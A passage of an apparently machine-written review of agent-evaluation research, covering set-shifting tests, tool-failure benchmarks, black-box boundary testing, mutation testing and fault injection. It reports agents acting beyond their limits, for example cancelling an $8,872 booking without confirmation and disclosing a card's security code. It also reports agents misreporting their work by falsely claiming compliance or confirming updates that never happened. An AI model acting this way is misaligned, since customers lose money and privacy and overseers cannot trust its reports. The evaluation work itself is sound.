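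Suppose the rule changes from colour to shape without the player being told. The next card shows two red triangles, and the player puts it with the red card, as before, and is told this is wrong. A flexible player then tries shape or number and soon finds the new rule. Dropping the old rule in response to feedback is called set-shifting. A player who keeps matching by colour is making perseverative errors, which come from persisting with a rule that used to be right. This failure resembles the Einstellung effect, except that here the player keeps getting feedback that the familiar method no longer works.

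Studies seem to disagree about how well language models do on this test. In *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64 cards each and changed the rule after ten correct matches in a row. When the models read descriptions of the cards and answered directly, they completed an average of 0.3 to 0.5 runs of ten. When they reasoned step by step, they completed 4.6 to 5.0, compared with 4.7 for 30 people. The results were similar when the researchers disguised the test as a survey of alien planets with different orbits, atmospheres and numbers of moons, so the models weren't just remembering a famous test.

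In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same three models plus o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The three models and o4-mini made more correct matches than the 120 human participants, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the participants. Both people and models were told that the rule could change, which makes the test easier.

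Li and colleagues also found that most of the models' errors were perseverative, except for DeepSeek-R1's, whereas people made more errors of other kinds. They see this as a sign that the models don't think like people, but very good play also produces mostly perseverative errors. After each change, a perfect player makes one unavoidable error with the old rule, then chooses between the two remaining rules and is wrong half the time. If the unavoidable error counts as perseverative, as the paper's definition suggests, a perfect player makes twice as many perseverative errors as other errors. People in Hao and colleagues' study also made more perseverative errors than other errors, 6.9 compared with 2.8.

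In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, every model did much worse than people, who usually get 70–80% of the cards right. The researchers used six open models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some prompts even spelled out a strategy, including advice to choose a different rule after an incorrect match. Two small reasoning models did no better.

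Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) tested ten models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, and their results suggest that the choice of models explains much of this disagreement. They scored each completed rule by dividing five, the number of correct matches needed in a row, by the number of cards it took. On the easier text version, GPT-5 scored 0.85, about the same as 11 people who could look back at their earlier moves (0.86), while Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.23. When the cards were pictures, Grok 4.1 Fast's score fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The rules were the same, so it may well have misread the pictures, which would lower its score even if it could change rules well.

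The strongest models therefore do about as well as people when they read the cards as text and can reason before answering. This doesn't guarantee that an agent will cope with a broken tool. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) points out that the WCST only requires a shift between categories given in advance. In its own test, an agent has to learn which objects activate a device. At first the device needs A and B together, but later, without warning, C alone is enough. The agent has to work out both which objects matter and what kind of rule applies. Sorting cards is also the player's only task in the WCST, whereas an agent may find a way to finish its task without the broken tool.

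### Three groups of tools for the same job

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) replaces the cards with tools. In the main experiment, a user asks an agent to arrange a meeting, for example 75 minutes for Hiroshi and Lena on Tuesday morning. The agent should check their preferences, time zones and the available rooms, look up a free slot, and draft an email without sending it.

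For the look-up, the agent has three groups of five tools. All 15 take the same inputs and return the same kind of result, but they have different descriptions and different names, such as `calendar_lookup` and `freebusy_conflict_check`. Each group comes with a short file of instructions, none of which suggests that any group is better than the others. Only one group works at any time. The others return a bare failure signal, so these are reported faults, but the agent isn't told when the working group changes.

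The longest runs have 90 turns, each with a new request:

| Turns | Group that works |
|---|---|
| 1–15 | A |
| 16–40 | B |
| 41–65 | A, B or C, depending on the branch |
| 66–90 | A, B or C, depending on the branch |

At the end of turn 40, Ye saved the whole session and resumed it in three separate branches. In one, the working group went back to A; in another, it moved to C, which had never worked before; and in the third, it stayed at B. The branches that had changed split in the same way after turn 65. A run can include up to three changes, and branches from the same session have identical histories up to the split.

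The branch without a change is a control. Suppose that after a change, an agent makes only half of its look-up calls to the group that works. It may have adapted badly, or it may have spread its calls over several groups all along. The tester can tell which by checking what the same agent did from the same saved session when nothing changed.

### How the score works

The target share $s_k$ is the share of look-up calls that go to the working group during the period after change $k$. Set-shifting accuracy is the product of these shares:

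$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of points at which the schedule could change, so a period without a change counts too. The table shows what four hypothetical agents would score on the path from A to B and back to A, with 25 turns after each change.

| What the agent does | Shares | $\Phi$ | Look-ups that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls one tool from A and one from B every turn | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 100% |
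| Calls one tool from every group every turn | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.11 | 100% |
| Makes one failed call after each change, then uses only the working group | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.92 | 100% |
| Never stops using A | 0, 1 | 0 | 50% |

The first three agents always get a slot for the user, but their scores range from 0.11 to 0.92. Accuracy also falls with every further change, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. After a third change, the first agent's score would be 0.125. The score therefore measures how narrowly an agent concentrates on the working group.

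For this reason, Ye also reports task completion. A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working look-up tool, uses the other tools the request needs, and doesn't do anything the user hasn't asked for, such as sending the email.

### What the four models did

Ye ran each model 16 times in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness. Each table cell shows set-shifting accuracy, then the share of tasks completed in turns 41–65.

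| Model | B keeps working | Back to A | New group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 / 98% | 0.27 / 100% | 0.14 / 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.82 / 94% | 0.41 / 75% | 0.38 / 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64 / 80% | 0.45 / 74% | 0.15 / 39% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22 / 100% | 0.31 / 99% | 0.06 / 60% |

GPT-5.5's accuracy after the return to A was almost the same as when nothing changed, so its low score there didn't come from a failure to adapt. It usually called the working group together with one or both of the others. The move to C, however, lowered completion by 11 percentage points. On the longer path A, B, A, C, even GPT-5.5, the best of the four models, completed only 69% of the tasks after the last change and left out the new working group in 31% of turns.

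DeepSeek had the highest accuracy of the four models on two of these three paths, but it completed fewer tasks than GPT-5.5 on all of them. Its average combines runs in which it used the working group almost exclusively with runs in which it settled on one group early and kept calling it long after it had stopped working. DeepSeek called the same set of groups on every turn in half of the periods after a possible change. MiMo and Gemini did so in 66%, and GPT-5.5 in 9%.

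An agent that misses the new group is perseverating only if it had adopted the old one. Ye counted a run as having adopted B if at least 80% of the look-up calls in turns 36–40 went to that group. DeepSeek had adopted B in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When the agents in these runs later left out the working group, they almost always went back to B, as in a perseverative error on the card test. MiMo had adopted B in only two runs, so most of its failures are better described as never having settled on B than as being unable to leave it.

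MiMo's accuracy was higher after the return to A than when B kept working, because MiMo still favoured A while B was the working group. A high share after a return to an earlier group therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent adapted, since it may never have stopped favouring that group. Multiplying the shares partly corrects for this, because such an agent has a low share in the period when B worked.

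The changes before the latest one mattered little. Agents' final shares after the sequences A, B, A, B and A, B, C, B were within 0.06 of each other.

### Could the agents shift if someone told them to?

Ye then added a few sentences to the agent's instructions, telling it to keep using the tool that had succeeded most recently, to switch to another group as soon as a tool failed, and to avoid mixing groups in the same turn. The table compares eight runs that used these sentences with the original 16. Accuracy is averaged over all the paths. The last column covers the turns when C was the working group and gives the share in which the agent didn't call it.

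| Model | Accuracy without the prompt | Accuracy with it | Turns that missed the new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% → 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% → 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% → 52% |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek were clearly able to shift, but they had not done so reliably because nothing in their instructions made it a priority. Developers can easily address this by adding three sentences to the instructions.

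However, GPT-5.5's rise from 0.14 to 0.86 exaggerates the improvement, because the agent was instructed not to mix groups and the score rewards exactly that. On the paths that ended with A or B, GPT-5.5 had already completed 92–100% of its tasks, so most of its gain there must come from dropping unnecessary calls. The share of turns that missed the new group fell from 18% to zero, which is better evidence that it adapted more reliably. Ye could separate the two effects by telling the agent to switch after a failure without telling it to avoid mixing groups.

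The results for MiMo and Gemini are harder to interpret because the models may be unable to shift, or may not have followed this particular prompt. De Langis and colleagues' small models also did badly on the card test even when given an explicit strategy, which suggests that weaker models need more than advice. Ye likewise links the response to general ability, since GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek score higher than the other two on a public index of model capability. But this link is little more than a guess, because it rests on four models, two of which are one point apart on that index.

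A run that Ye prints in full suggests another explanation for MiMo's behavior. The user wanted a meeting on Tuesday morning, and after the change to C, every look-up tool that MiMo tried failed. MiMo wrote that the tools had returned "false" for morning availability, and drafted an email about the lack of free slots. It apparently read the failure signal as an answer, so it had no reason to switch tools. "False" from a calendar could easily mean that nobody is free, whereas "incorrect" on the card test is unambiguous.

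Ye also tested a clearer message saying that the tool was temporarily unavailable. It made almost no difference to accuracy, which went from 0.06 to 0.05 for GPT-5.5 and stayed at about 0.35 for DeepSeek. Ye concludes that uninformative feedback alone doesn't explain the rigid behaviour. That seems right for these two models, although they had only five and four runs with the new message. The test didn't include MiMo, the model that seems to have misread the signal. The word "temporarily" may also have encouraged agents to try the same tool again on the next request. Woo and colleagues, for example, advised models to retry after temporary errors.

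The printed runs also show that some failures made little difference to the user. In one, DeepSeek had settled on A and ignored both changes. When its look-ups failed, it took a time of 1:30 p.m. from the time-zone tool, wrote the draft and finished. In another, with the added instructions, DeepSeek found the working group but proposed the same time and room. The successful look-up did not improve the result, since both drafts ignored the user's request for a morning meeting. At least in this example, the agent could finish without the tool it was supposed to look for, so it lost nothing by giving up. It would have a stronger reason to switch in a test where only the working group could supply the answer.

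### Is it a mistake to call several tools?

Ye accepts that calling several groups can be reasonable, and recommends separately reporting completion, use of the working group and the number of groups called. Extra calls take time and may run into rate limits, but they protect the user if one service fails.

An agent may also call several groups because it treats them as sources of different information. Ye tested this with two other sets of simulated tools, one for investigating faults in computer systems and one for managing files across several storage providers. The descriptions presented the groups either as rivals that could each do the whole job or as parts of one service. With five groups of storage tools, GPT-5.5 called an average of 1.15 groups per turn when they were described as rivals and all five when they were described as parts. Its accuracy was 0.28 with the rivals and zero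 with the parts.

That zero isn't evidence of a fault in the agent. In the version for computer faults, the instructions for each group ended with the sentence "To see the whole picture, you need all of them." An agent that follows this advice will call every group on every turn, which the metric penalises. Describing the tools as rivals didn't always help. With that description, Gemini cut its calls to the storage tools from 3.5 groups to 1.2, but it mostly chose a group that didn't work, and its accuracy only reached 0.04.

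Hedging is harder to justify in the meeting task, where the descriptions were neutral. When B worked from turn 16 through turn 65, GPT-5.5 still sent about half of its look-up calls in turns 41–65 to A and C. Because the agent can see when a call fails, it could have called B alone and tried the others only after a failure. It would have completed just as many tasks with about half the calls.

Hedging makes more sense when a tool can return a wrong value without an error, because an agent that checks two calendars can notice that they disagree. Ye's test has no silent errors of this kind, so an agent gains nothing there by checking one tool against another. The test also uses look-ups, which are safe to repeat, but an agent that hedged with booking tools could buy the customer several tickets.

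### Simulated tools that always fail

The study has a single author and simulated tools, and the main comparison covers only four models. To check whether the results depended on the harness, Ye also tested GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and MiMo in pi, another open-source harness, with four runs each. They behaved much as they had in Hermes. In a smaller experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 behaved like GPT-5.5 after the move to C. It completed 99% of the tasks, but only 34% of its look-up calls went to the working group. When A became the working group again, that share rose to 97%. This experiment had only six runs for each of the two changes.

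In all of these runs, a working group never fails and the other groups always do, so one failure shows that something has changed. Real tools also fail temporarily, so an agent that always switches after one failure would abandon a good tool because of a single time-out. Ye suggests making reliability probabilistic in future tests. If the working group succeeded on, say, 90% of calls and the others on 20%, one failure would be weak evidence of a change, while three in a row would be strong evidence. The added prompt, which tells the agent to switch as soon as a tool fails, might then lower the agent's score.

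## Testing limits and required checks in an agent's workflow

An agent that has found a working tool can still misuse it by passing a value the tool shouldn't accept or by calling the tool before making a required check. A tester can usually list a tool's accepted values in advance, but without access to the agent's instructions, the tester has to discover the required checks by talking to the agent.

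### Counting the limits that tests reach

A tester who tries extreme values needs to know which ones are still untested. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a measure called boundary coverage. For each parameter of each tool, the tester lists the smallest and largest accepted values, or representative extremes such as an empty list. If $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of known boundaries and $\mathcal{B}_{\text{tested}}$ is the set that the tests have reached, then

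$$C_{\text{boundary}} = \frac{|\mathcal{B}_{\text{tested}}|}{|\mathcal{B}|}$$

A boundary counts as tested if the agent called the tool at least once with a value at or near it.

Suppose an airline's booking tool accepts one to five passengers and travel dates from 16 to 30 May. That gives four limits.

| Test | Passengers | Date | New limits reached | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 May | None | 0% |
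| 2 | 5 | 20 May | Five passengers | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 30 May | Last date | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 16 May | One passenger, first date | 100% |

Bhardwaj's definition treats a parameter's minimum and maximum as a single boundary. Read literally, it gives this tool only two boundaries, so the suite reaches 100% after the third test without testing either lower limit. Counting each limit separately is safer.

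The measure also counts only calls to the tool. If a customer asks for six seats and the agent correctly refuses, it makes no call, so the test adds nothing to coverage even though it is useful. Bhardwaj, the author, argues that tests with higher coverage find more faults, but the published results include no figures for boundary coverage.

### Reaching a verdict when runs vary

Coverage records that a test took place, not whether the agent passed. To reach a verdict, AgentAssay runs each test $n$ times and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate. If the agent passes $k$ of the $n$ runs and $z = 1.96$, the interval is

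$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \pm z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

The tester chooses the lowest acceptable pass rate. The verdict is a pass if the whole interval is at or above that threshold, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise. In Bhardwaj's example, the threshold is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs:

| Runs | Passed | Lower end of interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
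| 50 | 45 | 79% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 83% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | Just over 85% | Pass |

A threshold of 85% would be far too low for a check such as asking for consent before a payment. If the tester raises it to 99%, even an agent that never fails needs 381 runs to reach it, because the lower end of the interval for a perfect record is $n/(n + z^2)$.

AgentAssay can also save runs by assessing the evidence after each one and stopping once it is strong enough. In experiments with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models, this took an average of 22 runs instead of a fixed 100. But the pass rate was 100% throughout, so the experiments don't show how reliably the method would catch an agent that had become worse.

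### A legal value at the wrong moment

Suppose a customer asks what it would cost to fly five people on 30 May. The agent should quote the fare and wait for her to agree before calling the booking tool. If it calls the tool as soon as she asks the price, it spends her money without permission, but the call contains the same legal values and adds the same amount to boundary coverage as one made after she agreed.

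The difference is in what happened before the call, so a tester checking a workflow boundary such as the customer's consent has to examine the order of events as well as the call's arguments.

Agents often skip such checks even in runs that end correctly. *PolicyGuide* (2026) examined successful runs in which an agent had changed the database. A ReAct agent made 25.4% of its changes on airline tasks, and 47.6% on shop tasks, without a look-up that the policy required beforehand. For example, an agent might cancel a booking without checking when the customer made it, and happen to be right because the booking was less than 24 hours old.

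### Finding the checks through conversation

Customers and outside testers can't see an agent's policy or tool calls. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, built a tester for this situation, called AgentEval. It can start a new conversation, send a message and read the reply, and nothing else. It works like this:

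1. **Explore the agent.** AgentEval holds 12 conversations of up to six turns each. It first asks what the agent can do, then completes two ordinary tasks and repeats an earlier request to see whether the agent responds consistently. In the remaining conversations, a language model looks for behaviour that the earlier ones didn't cover well.
2. **Label the turns.** A language model reads all the conversations and gives each turn two short labels, one for what the user did and one for what the agent did. "What is your reservation code?" and "Could you give me the booking reference?" get the same label.
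3. **Build a graph.** Each kind of agent activity becomes a node. If one activity directly follows another in any conversation, the program draws an edge between them and records what the user did in between. This step is simple counting and needs no language model.
4. **Choose a target.** AgentEval goes through the nodes a few at a time and has a language model write tests for each group, up to 50 tests per agent.
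5. **Return to that point.** Each test runs in a new conversation. A language model plays the user and follows the recorded route to the target, adapting its wording to the agent's replies.
6. **Change one thing.** The simulated user leaves something out, gives an ambiguous value, or confirms or continues too early.
7. **Judge the conversation.** A separate call to a language model compares the transcript with the test's criteria and returns pass, fail or inconclusive.

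The graph is a directly-follows graph, a standard tool for reconstructing business processes from records. It can contain routes that nobody has observed from start to finish, because it joins steps from different conversations. AgentEval therefore requires each boundary test to cite conversations related to its target.

### Saying yes before the agent asks

In one of the exploratory conversations, AgentEval poses as an airline customer and asks to cancel a reservation. The agent lists three bookings and asks which one to cancel and why. The customer names booking Z7GOZK and cites a change of plans. The agent says that the booking is eligible and asks whether to go ahead. The customer says yes, and the agent reports that it has cancelled the booking. In another conversation, the customer picks an ineligible booking, and the agent refuses to cancel it.

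This part of the graph looks roughly like this:

| Agent's activity | Customer's action | Agent's next activity |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the bookings | Names an eligible one and gives a reason | Asks for confirmation |
| Lists the bookings | Names an ineligible one | Refuses and explains the policy |
| Asks for confirmation | Says yes | Reports the cancellation |

A test of the confirmation step could follow the same route but have the customer add "yes, go ahead" when she names the booking. A correct agent still states what it is about to cancel and asks for her agreement, because she can't give informed consent to details she hasn't seen. An agent that immediately reports a cancellation fails. Another test could have her insist on a cancellation the agent has just refused.

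AgentEval can't read the airline's policy, so it infers that confirmation is required because the agent asked for it before every cancellation in the exploratory conversations. This is a reasonable guess, but agents also do things that no rule requires, such as asking for a reason twice. A test based on such behavior could fail an agent that has followed the policy.

Lin and colleagues don't report the result of the early "yes", but a related test exposed a serious fault. The simulated customer asked to cancel a business-class round trip for two, gave a reason, and planned to withdraw the request in her next message. The agent immediately cancelled the $8,872 booking without saying what it would do or asking her to confirm. An online shop's agent made the same mistake with a $360.55 order.

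Other tests exposed different missing checks. A bank's agent closed a credit-card account while a replacement card was in the post, even though its search had just returned the rule against this. When a customer gave the wrong details for a debit card, the same bank's agent disclosed the correct ones, including the security code.

### Results on four agents

The researchers tested agents for an airline, an online shop, a telecoms company and a bank, all from the latest version of $\tau$-bench. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. MiMo-V2.6-Pro wrote the tests, simulated the customer and judged the conversations. They explored the banking agent for longer, with 16 conversations of up to ten turns each. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

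| Agent | Valid tests | Distinct boundaries | Duplicate tests | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 98% | 46.0 | 7% | 3% |
| Shop | 95% | 42.6 | 10% | 4% |
| Telecoms | 96% | 38.8 | 19% | 4% |
| Bank | 89% | 42.4 | 5% | 7% |

Two tests count as covering the same "boundary" only if they share a workflow, rule and success criteria and the customer does the same kind of thing in both. Confirming too early and withdrawing before confirmation count as two boundaries, even though both test the rule about consent. The number of separate rules tested may therefore be much lower than 46.

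These counts also don't measure what share of an agent's boundaries the tests cover. AgentAssay calculates that share by dividing by the number of boundaries on a known list, but nobody has such a list for these agents. Each agent had at most 50 tests, so the count could not have exceeded 50.

The researchers also generated tests in three simpler ways to find out whether the graph helped. The first four columns of figures give the average number of distinct boundaries. The last column, calculated from the published averages, gives the total number of runs in which the researchers confirmed a real fault by hand.

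| How AgentEval chose the tests | Airline | Shop | Telecoms | Bank | Runs with confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the conversations alone | 36.4 | 36.2 | 38.2 | 39.0 | 32 |
| Around a randomly chosen turn | 31.2 | 31.6 | 28.0 | 36.2 | 39 |
| With a summary of the graph | 41.0 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 37.4 | 21 |
| Node by node | 46.0 | 42.6 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 43 |

Working through the graph node by node covered the most boundaries for all four agents. It covered 2.0 to 7.0 more than giving the model a summary of the graph, and 0.6 to 9.6 more than using the conversations alone. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the counts had standard deviations of 3 to 7 across repetitions. The telecoms difference of 0.6 is too small to mean anything. But the method probably has some real benefit, since it came first for every agent.

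It is less clear that wider coverage finds more faults. Tests around randomly chosen turns covered the fewest boundaries but exposed faults in 39 runs, almost as many as the full method's 43. Several runs may also have exposed the same fault. The graph evidently spreads tests over more situations, but there is only weak evidence that it helps developers find more faults.

The graph added little overhead. Exploring an agent, writing the boundary tests and running them took 0.6 to 1.8 hours on average.

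### An auditor with access to the source code

AgentEval's judge sees only the conversation, so somebody has to check its verdicts. The researchers gave this job to another language model, GLM-5.2, which they call the auditor. It could read each agent's source code, policy, database and tool calls. It rejected invalid tests, counted the distinct boundaries and decided whether each verdict was right. The false-alarm rate is

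$$\text{FAR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

where $FP$ is the number of runs that the judge failed although the agent had behaved correctly, and $TN$ is the number of correct passes.

The auditor can detect that an agent has charged the wrong amount even if the conversation looks fine. It comes from a different developer than the tester, which reduces the risk of a model favouring its own work. But an auditor error can affect every column in the results, including the number of boundaries.

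The researchers chose GLM-5.2 as the auditor because it agreed most closely with a human expert about which documented behaviours 26 airline tests covered. Its list and the expert's had an overlap of 0.94, where 1 means identical lists. These were functional tests, which replay ordinary tasks, so the comparison didn't measure how well the auditor counts boundaries or recognises faults.

The auditor labeled 81 failed boundary tests as exposing real faults, but the researchers confirmed only 43 when they later compared those runs with the policy and the tool calls. If the other 38 were false alarms that the published rates don't include, the overall false-alarm rate would be about 9%, roughly twice the rate based on the auditor's labels.

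Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false reports when real faults are rare. By a rough calculation from the published rates, the judge marked about 115 runs as failures across all four agents and five repetitions. With 43 confirmed faults, a developer who investigated every failure would find a real fault in a little over a third of them.

The auditor could also have missed faults. The researchers report no comparable hand check of all the runs it labelled as correct passes, so the number of faults that both models overlooked is unknown.

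### Planting faults to test the tests

When an agent has few known faults, it is hard to measure how many faults a test suite misses. Software engineers therefore plant faults on purpose, which is called mutation testing. Each altered version of the program is called a mutant, and a test suite kills a mutant if it detects the change.

Lin and colleagues planted two kinds of fault. In a process fault, the agent skips a required check or step, and in a value fault, it states something wrong, such as an incorrect price. They put the faults into recorded conversations, where the judge only had to notice them, and into working agents, where a test also had to trigger them.

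| Where the fault was | How the researchers planted it | Detected on average |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conversation | Edited one of the agent's replies | 74.3 of 89 (83%) |
| Agent's instructions | Changed one rule of the policy | 28.0 of 32 (88%) |
| Agent's tools | Made a tool return or save wrong data | 17.0 of 29 (59%) |

They report detection by where the fault was, so the results don't show whether skipped checks were easier to detect than wrong values.

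The online shop had the lowest score for tools, at 43%. Its agent often worked out the right value from the context and ignored the faulty tool. At other times it noticed the problem and passed the customer to a human, and the judge marked the run inconclusive. The agent handled the fault well in these cases, so the low score is only partly due to weak tests.

These detection rates are probably higher than AgentEval would achieve on unknown faults. The researchers used only tests they had confirmed as valid, planted faults related to what those tests checked, and made sure each fault could be visible in the conversation.

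Testers can also use planted faults to compare test suites. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, made 1,084 faulty versions of ten multi-agent workflows. In one airline workflow, an agent that answers general questions must not change seats. If a fault gives it permission to change them, questions about baggage won't reveal the fault. A test has to ask that agent for a different seat, and even then the agent may decline despite having permission.

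They ran the workflows on GPT-4.1 mini and compared four suites:

| Test suite | Faults detected from changed behaviour | Faults detected from a forbidden tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled on a developer's quick checks | 71.7% | 55.9% |
| Modelled on tests of task success | 56.0% | 50.3% |
| Random sample of tests | 48.8% | 40.1% |
| One test for every agent, permission, restriction and handover | 100% | 100% |

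The scores in the last row are perfect because the researchers counted only faults that at least one relevant test in that suite had detected. Ordinary tests of task success missed about half of the faults that allowed a forbidden call, because none of them included a request for something the agent shouldn't do.

The paper gives more prominence to a different result, that the three smaller suites caught only 19% to 28% of cases in which a restriction had disappeared. But by the paper's own definitions, this fault leaves the tool unavailable, because removing a restriction doesn't grant permission, so the low detection rates don't mean that the suites missed most of the dangerous changes.

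### What a chat-only tester can't see

AgentEval can test only what it finds during exploration, which misses some behaviours. Its functional tests, which come from the same exploratory conversations, covered 95% of the documented behaviours for the airline and shop agents but only 72% for the bank. The bank's graphs also had about 96 nodes on average, so 50 boundary tests were too few to give each node its own.

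A missing check is especially easy to overlook. If an agent never asks for confirmation during exploration, the graph has no confirmation step to test. A test of another step might still expose the problem, but only if the language model writing the tests infers that confirmation is required.

Developers who can see the workflow can use a more direct method. *Agentproof* (2026) presents a program that examines the workflow's graph without running the agent and reports any missing human-approval steps. It found no approval step in ten of 18 workflows, although some of these were low-risk tasks that arguably didn't need one. This method works only if the developer has laid out the workflow as a graph. In the airline example, the model decides when to ask for confirmation, so there may be no graph to examine.

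A chat-only tester also has little control over the conditions of a test. It can ask for five passengers or six, but it can't create a booking that is 24 hours and one minute old. Testing both sides of the 24-hour deadline requires access to the clock or the database.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every individual check but break the policy as a whole. Suppose an agent may pay up to $100 in compensation without a manager's approval. If it pays the same customer $90 three times, each payment passes the check, but the customer receives $270 without approval. AgentEval's boundary tests change one user action at a time, so they aren't designed to produce such a sequence.

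The most basic limitation is that a wrong action may leave no sign in the conversation. If a tool refunds $50 instead of $80 and the agent tells the customer she will get $80, the judge has no reason to fail the run. The same is true when an agent reports an update that never reached the database.

Asking the agent what it did is a poor substitute for checking. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow long written instructions, found that nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had complied. Agents often cited the sections they had broken. A developer can run AgentEval's tests and then inspect the tool calls and the database, which would expose the wrong refund, but an outside tester can see only what the agent reports.

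## Whether a fault-injection result supports the claim made from it

A developer who can read an agent's tool calls and the database can establish that the agent told a customer something false. To show that the agent ignored evidence, the developer must also establish that it saw the evidence. In *SSCBench*, an October 2026 preprint, He, Dong and colleagues examined 1,191 runs with injected faults to see how much this distinction matters when interpreting a test result.

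### What the agent had seen when it repeated the false report

Suppose an airline customer asks to move her return flight from 20 May to 22 May. The agent calls the tool that updates reservations. The test software sends the agent the usual confirmation but blocks the update, so the booking stays on 20 May. The agent then tells the customer that she is flying home on the 22nd.

What this false statement says about the agent depends on when, if ever, it saw the unchanged booking.

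| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | What happened after the false confirmation | What the false statement shows |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | It looked up the booking, then told her the 22nd | It overlooked or dismissed the evidence |
| After first use | It told her the 22nd, then looked up the booking | It trusted the tool before seeing any evidence against it |
| Never | It told her the 22nd and finished | It trusted the tool and didn't check |

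"First use" is the first step after the fault that depends on the affected fact. An agent can use the fact without treating it as true, for example by searching for the flight on the 22nd to find out whether the change went through. An agent adopts the fault if it treats the false information as true at least once during the run. An agent that charges a fee for the change has adopted the fault, even if it cautiously says the change "should" have gone through.

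Counterevidence also has a strict definition. It must come from an authoritative source, concern the same booking and request, and be enough for the agent to see the contradiction. A database entry the agent never read doesn't count, and neither does a doubt the agent itself expressed. In the online shop, a difference between the price on an order and the current catalogue price doesn't count either, because no rule requires them to match.

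Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, count an adoption only if the false information appears in the agent's final answer. Unlike He and colleagues, they don't count cases where an agent misinforms the customer and later corrects itself, so the two studies' rates aren't directly comparable.

Yang and colleagues instead use the model's own knowledge to test whether an agent had reason to doubt the tool. Their override rate is how often agents adopt a wrong search result on questions the model answers correctly without any tool. Across 14 models, agents adopted plausible wrong results 68.0% of the time overall, and the override rate was 56.4%. But a model's memory is weaker evidence than a database record. Many of the questions were about facts that change, so an agent that remembers last year's answer may be right to prefer a newer search result.

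### Four faults and the evidence against them

He and colleagues used $\tau$-bench's airline and online shop to test two DeepSeek models, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They injected four kinds of silent fault. The table covers one run per case and model.

| Fault | How the agent could get counterevidence | Counterevidence came before first use | Agent adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
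| Wrong return date (airline) | It arrived with the false value | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 |
| Wrong payment source (airline) | It arrived with the false value | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| Wrong product option (shop) | Match the ordered item to its product record | 40 of 91 | 47 of 58 |
| Blocked update (airline) | Read the booking again | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

The adoption figure for product options covers fewer runs because it leaves out some control cases.

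A case qualified for the study only if an agent could have obtained counterevidence in time. Let $h$ be the run up to and including the false reply, and let $\rho$ be a possible continuation. The researchers needed at least one continuation for which

$$T_E(h \,\|\, \rho) < T_S(h \,\|\, \rho) < \infty$$

Here $\|$ means "followed by", $T_E$ is the step at which the counterevidence is complete, and $T_S$ is the step of first use. The continuation could use only the agent's normal tools and permissions and the information available in that run. For the blocked update, the agent could look up the reservation again, since it already has the number.

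This rule excludes cases in which an agent had no way to discover the fault. For product options, the researchers screened 84 candidates to find 30 that qualified. A model also had to solve the fault-free version of a task before it attempted the faulty one. These requirements make the test fairer, but its adoption rates therefore don't estimate how often agents accept bad data in ordinary use.

The rule guarantees that evidence was available, but not that it was easy to notice. In the return-date cases, all five models adopted the false date every time, although the contradicting information was available to them. This supports the claim that the agents failed to use evidence they had, but it doesn't show whether they weighed that evidence and rejected it or never compared it with the false date.

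### Which claim each number supports

A tester could easily claim too much from the blocked update. Agents adopted the fault in 101 of the 141 runs. Of those 101 runs, the agent saw the unchanged booking before first use in only 17, saw it afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57.

To turn these counts into rates, a tester also needs to know how many runs could have tested each claim. By the published percentages, counterevidence arrived before first use in 57 runs, afterwards in 27, and never in 57. (The two 57s are a coincidence.)

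| Claim | Runs that can test it | Runs in which it happened |
|---|---|---|
| The agent relies on a false confirmation | 141 | 101 (72%) |
| The agent relies on it in a run where counterevidence appears at some point | 84 | 44 (52%) |
| The agent relies on it after seeing counterevidence | 57 | 17 (30%) |

All three rates are correct, but a tester who reported 72% as the rate at which agents ignore contrary evidence would be giving more than double the true figure. Agents always adopted the fault when the evidence came late or not at all, so the 72% depends heavily on how often they rechecked the booking before speaking.

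The models differed greatly in this respect. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, so two of the adoption counts could be off by one run.

| Model | Before first use | After first use | Never | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 | 18 or 19 of 30 |
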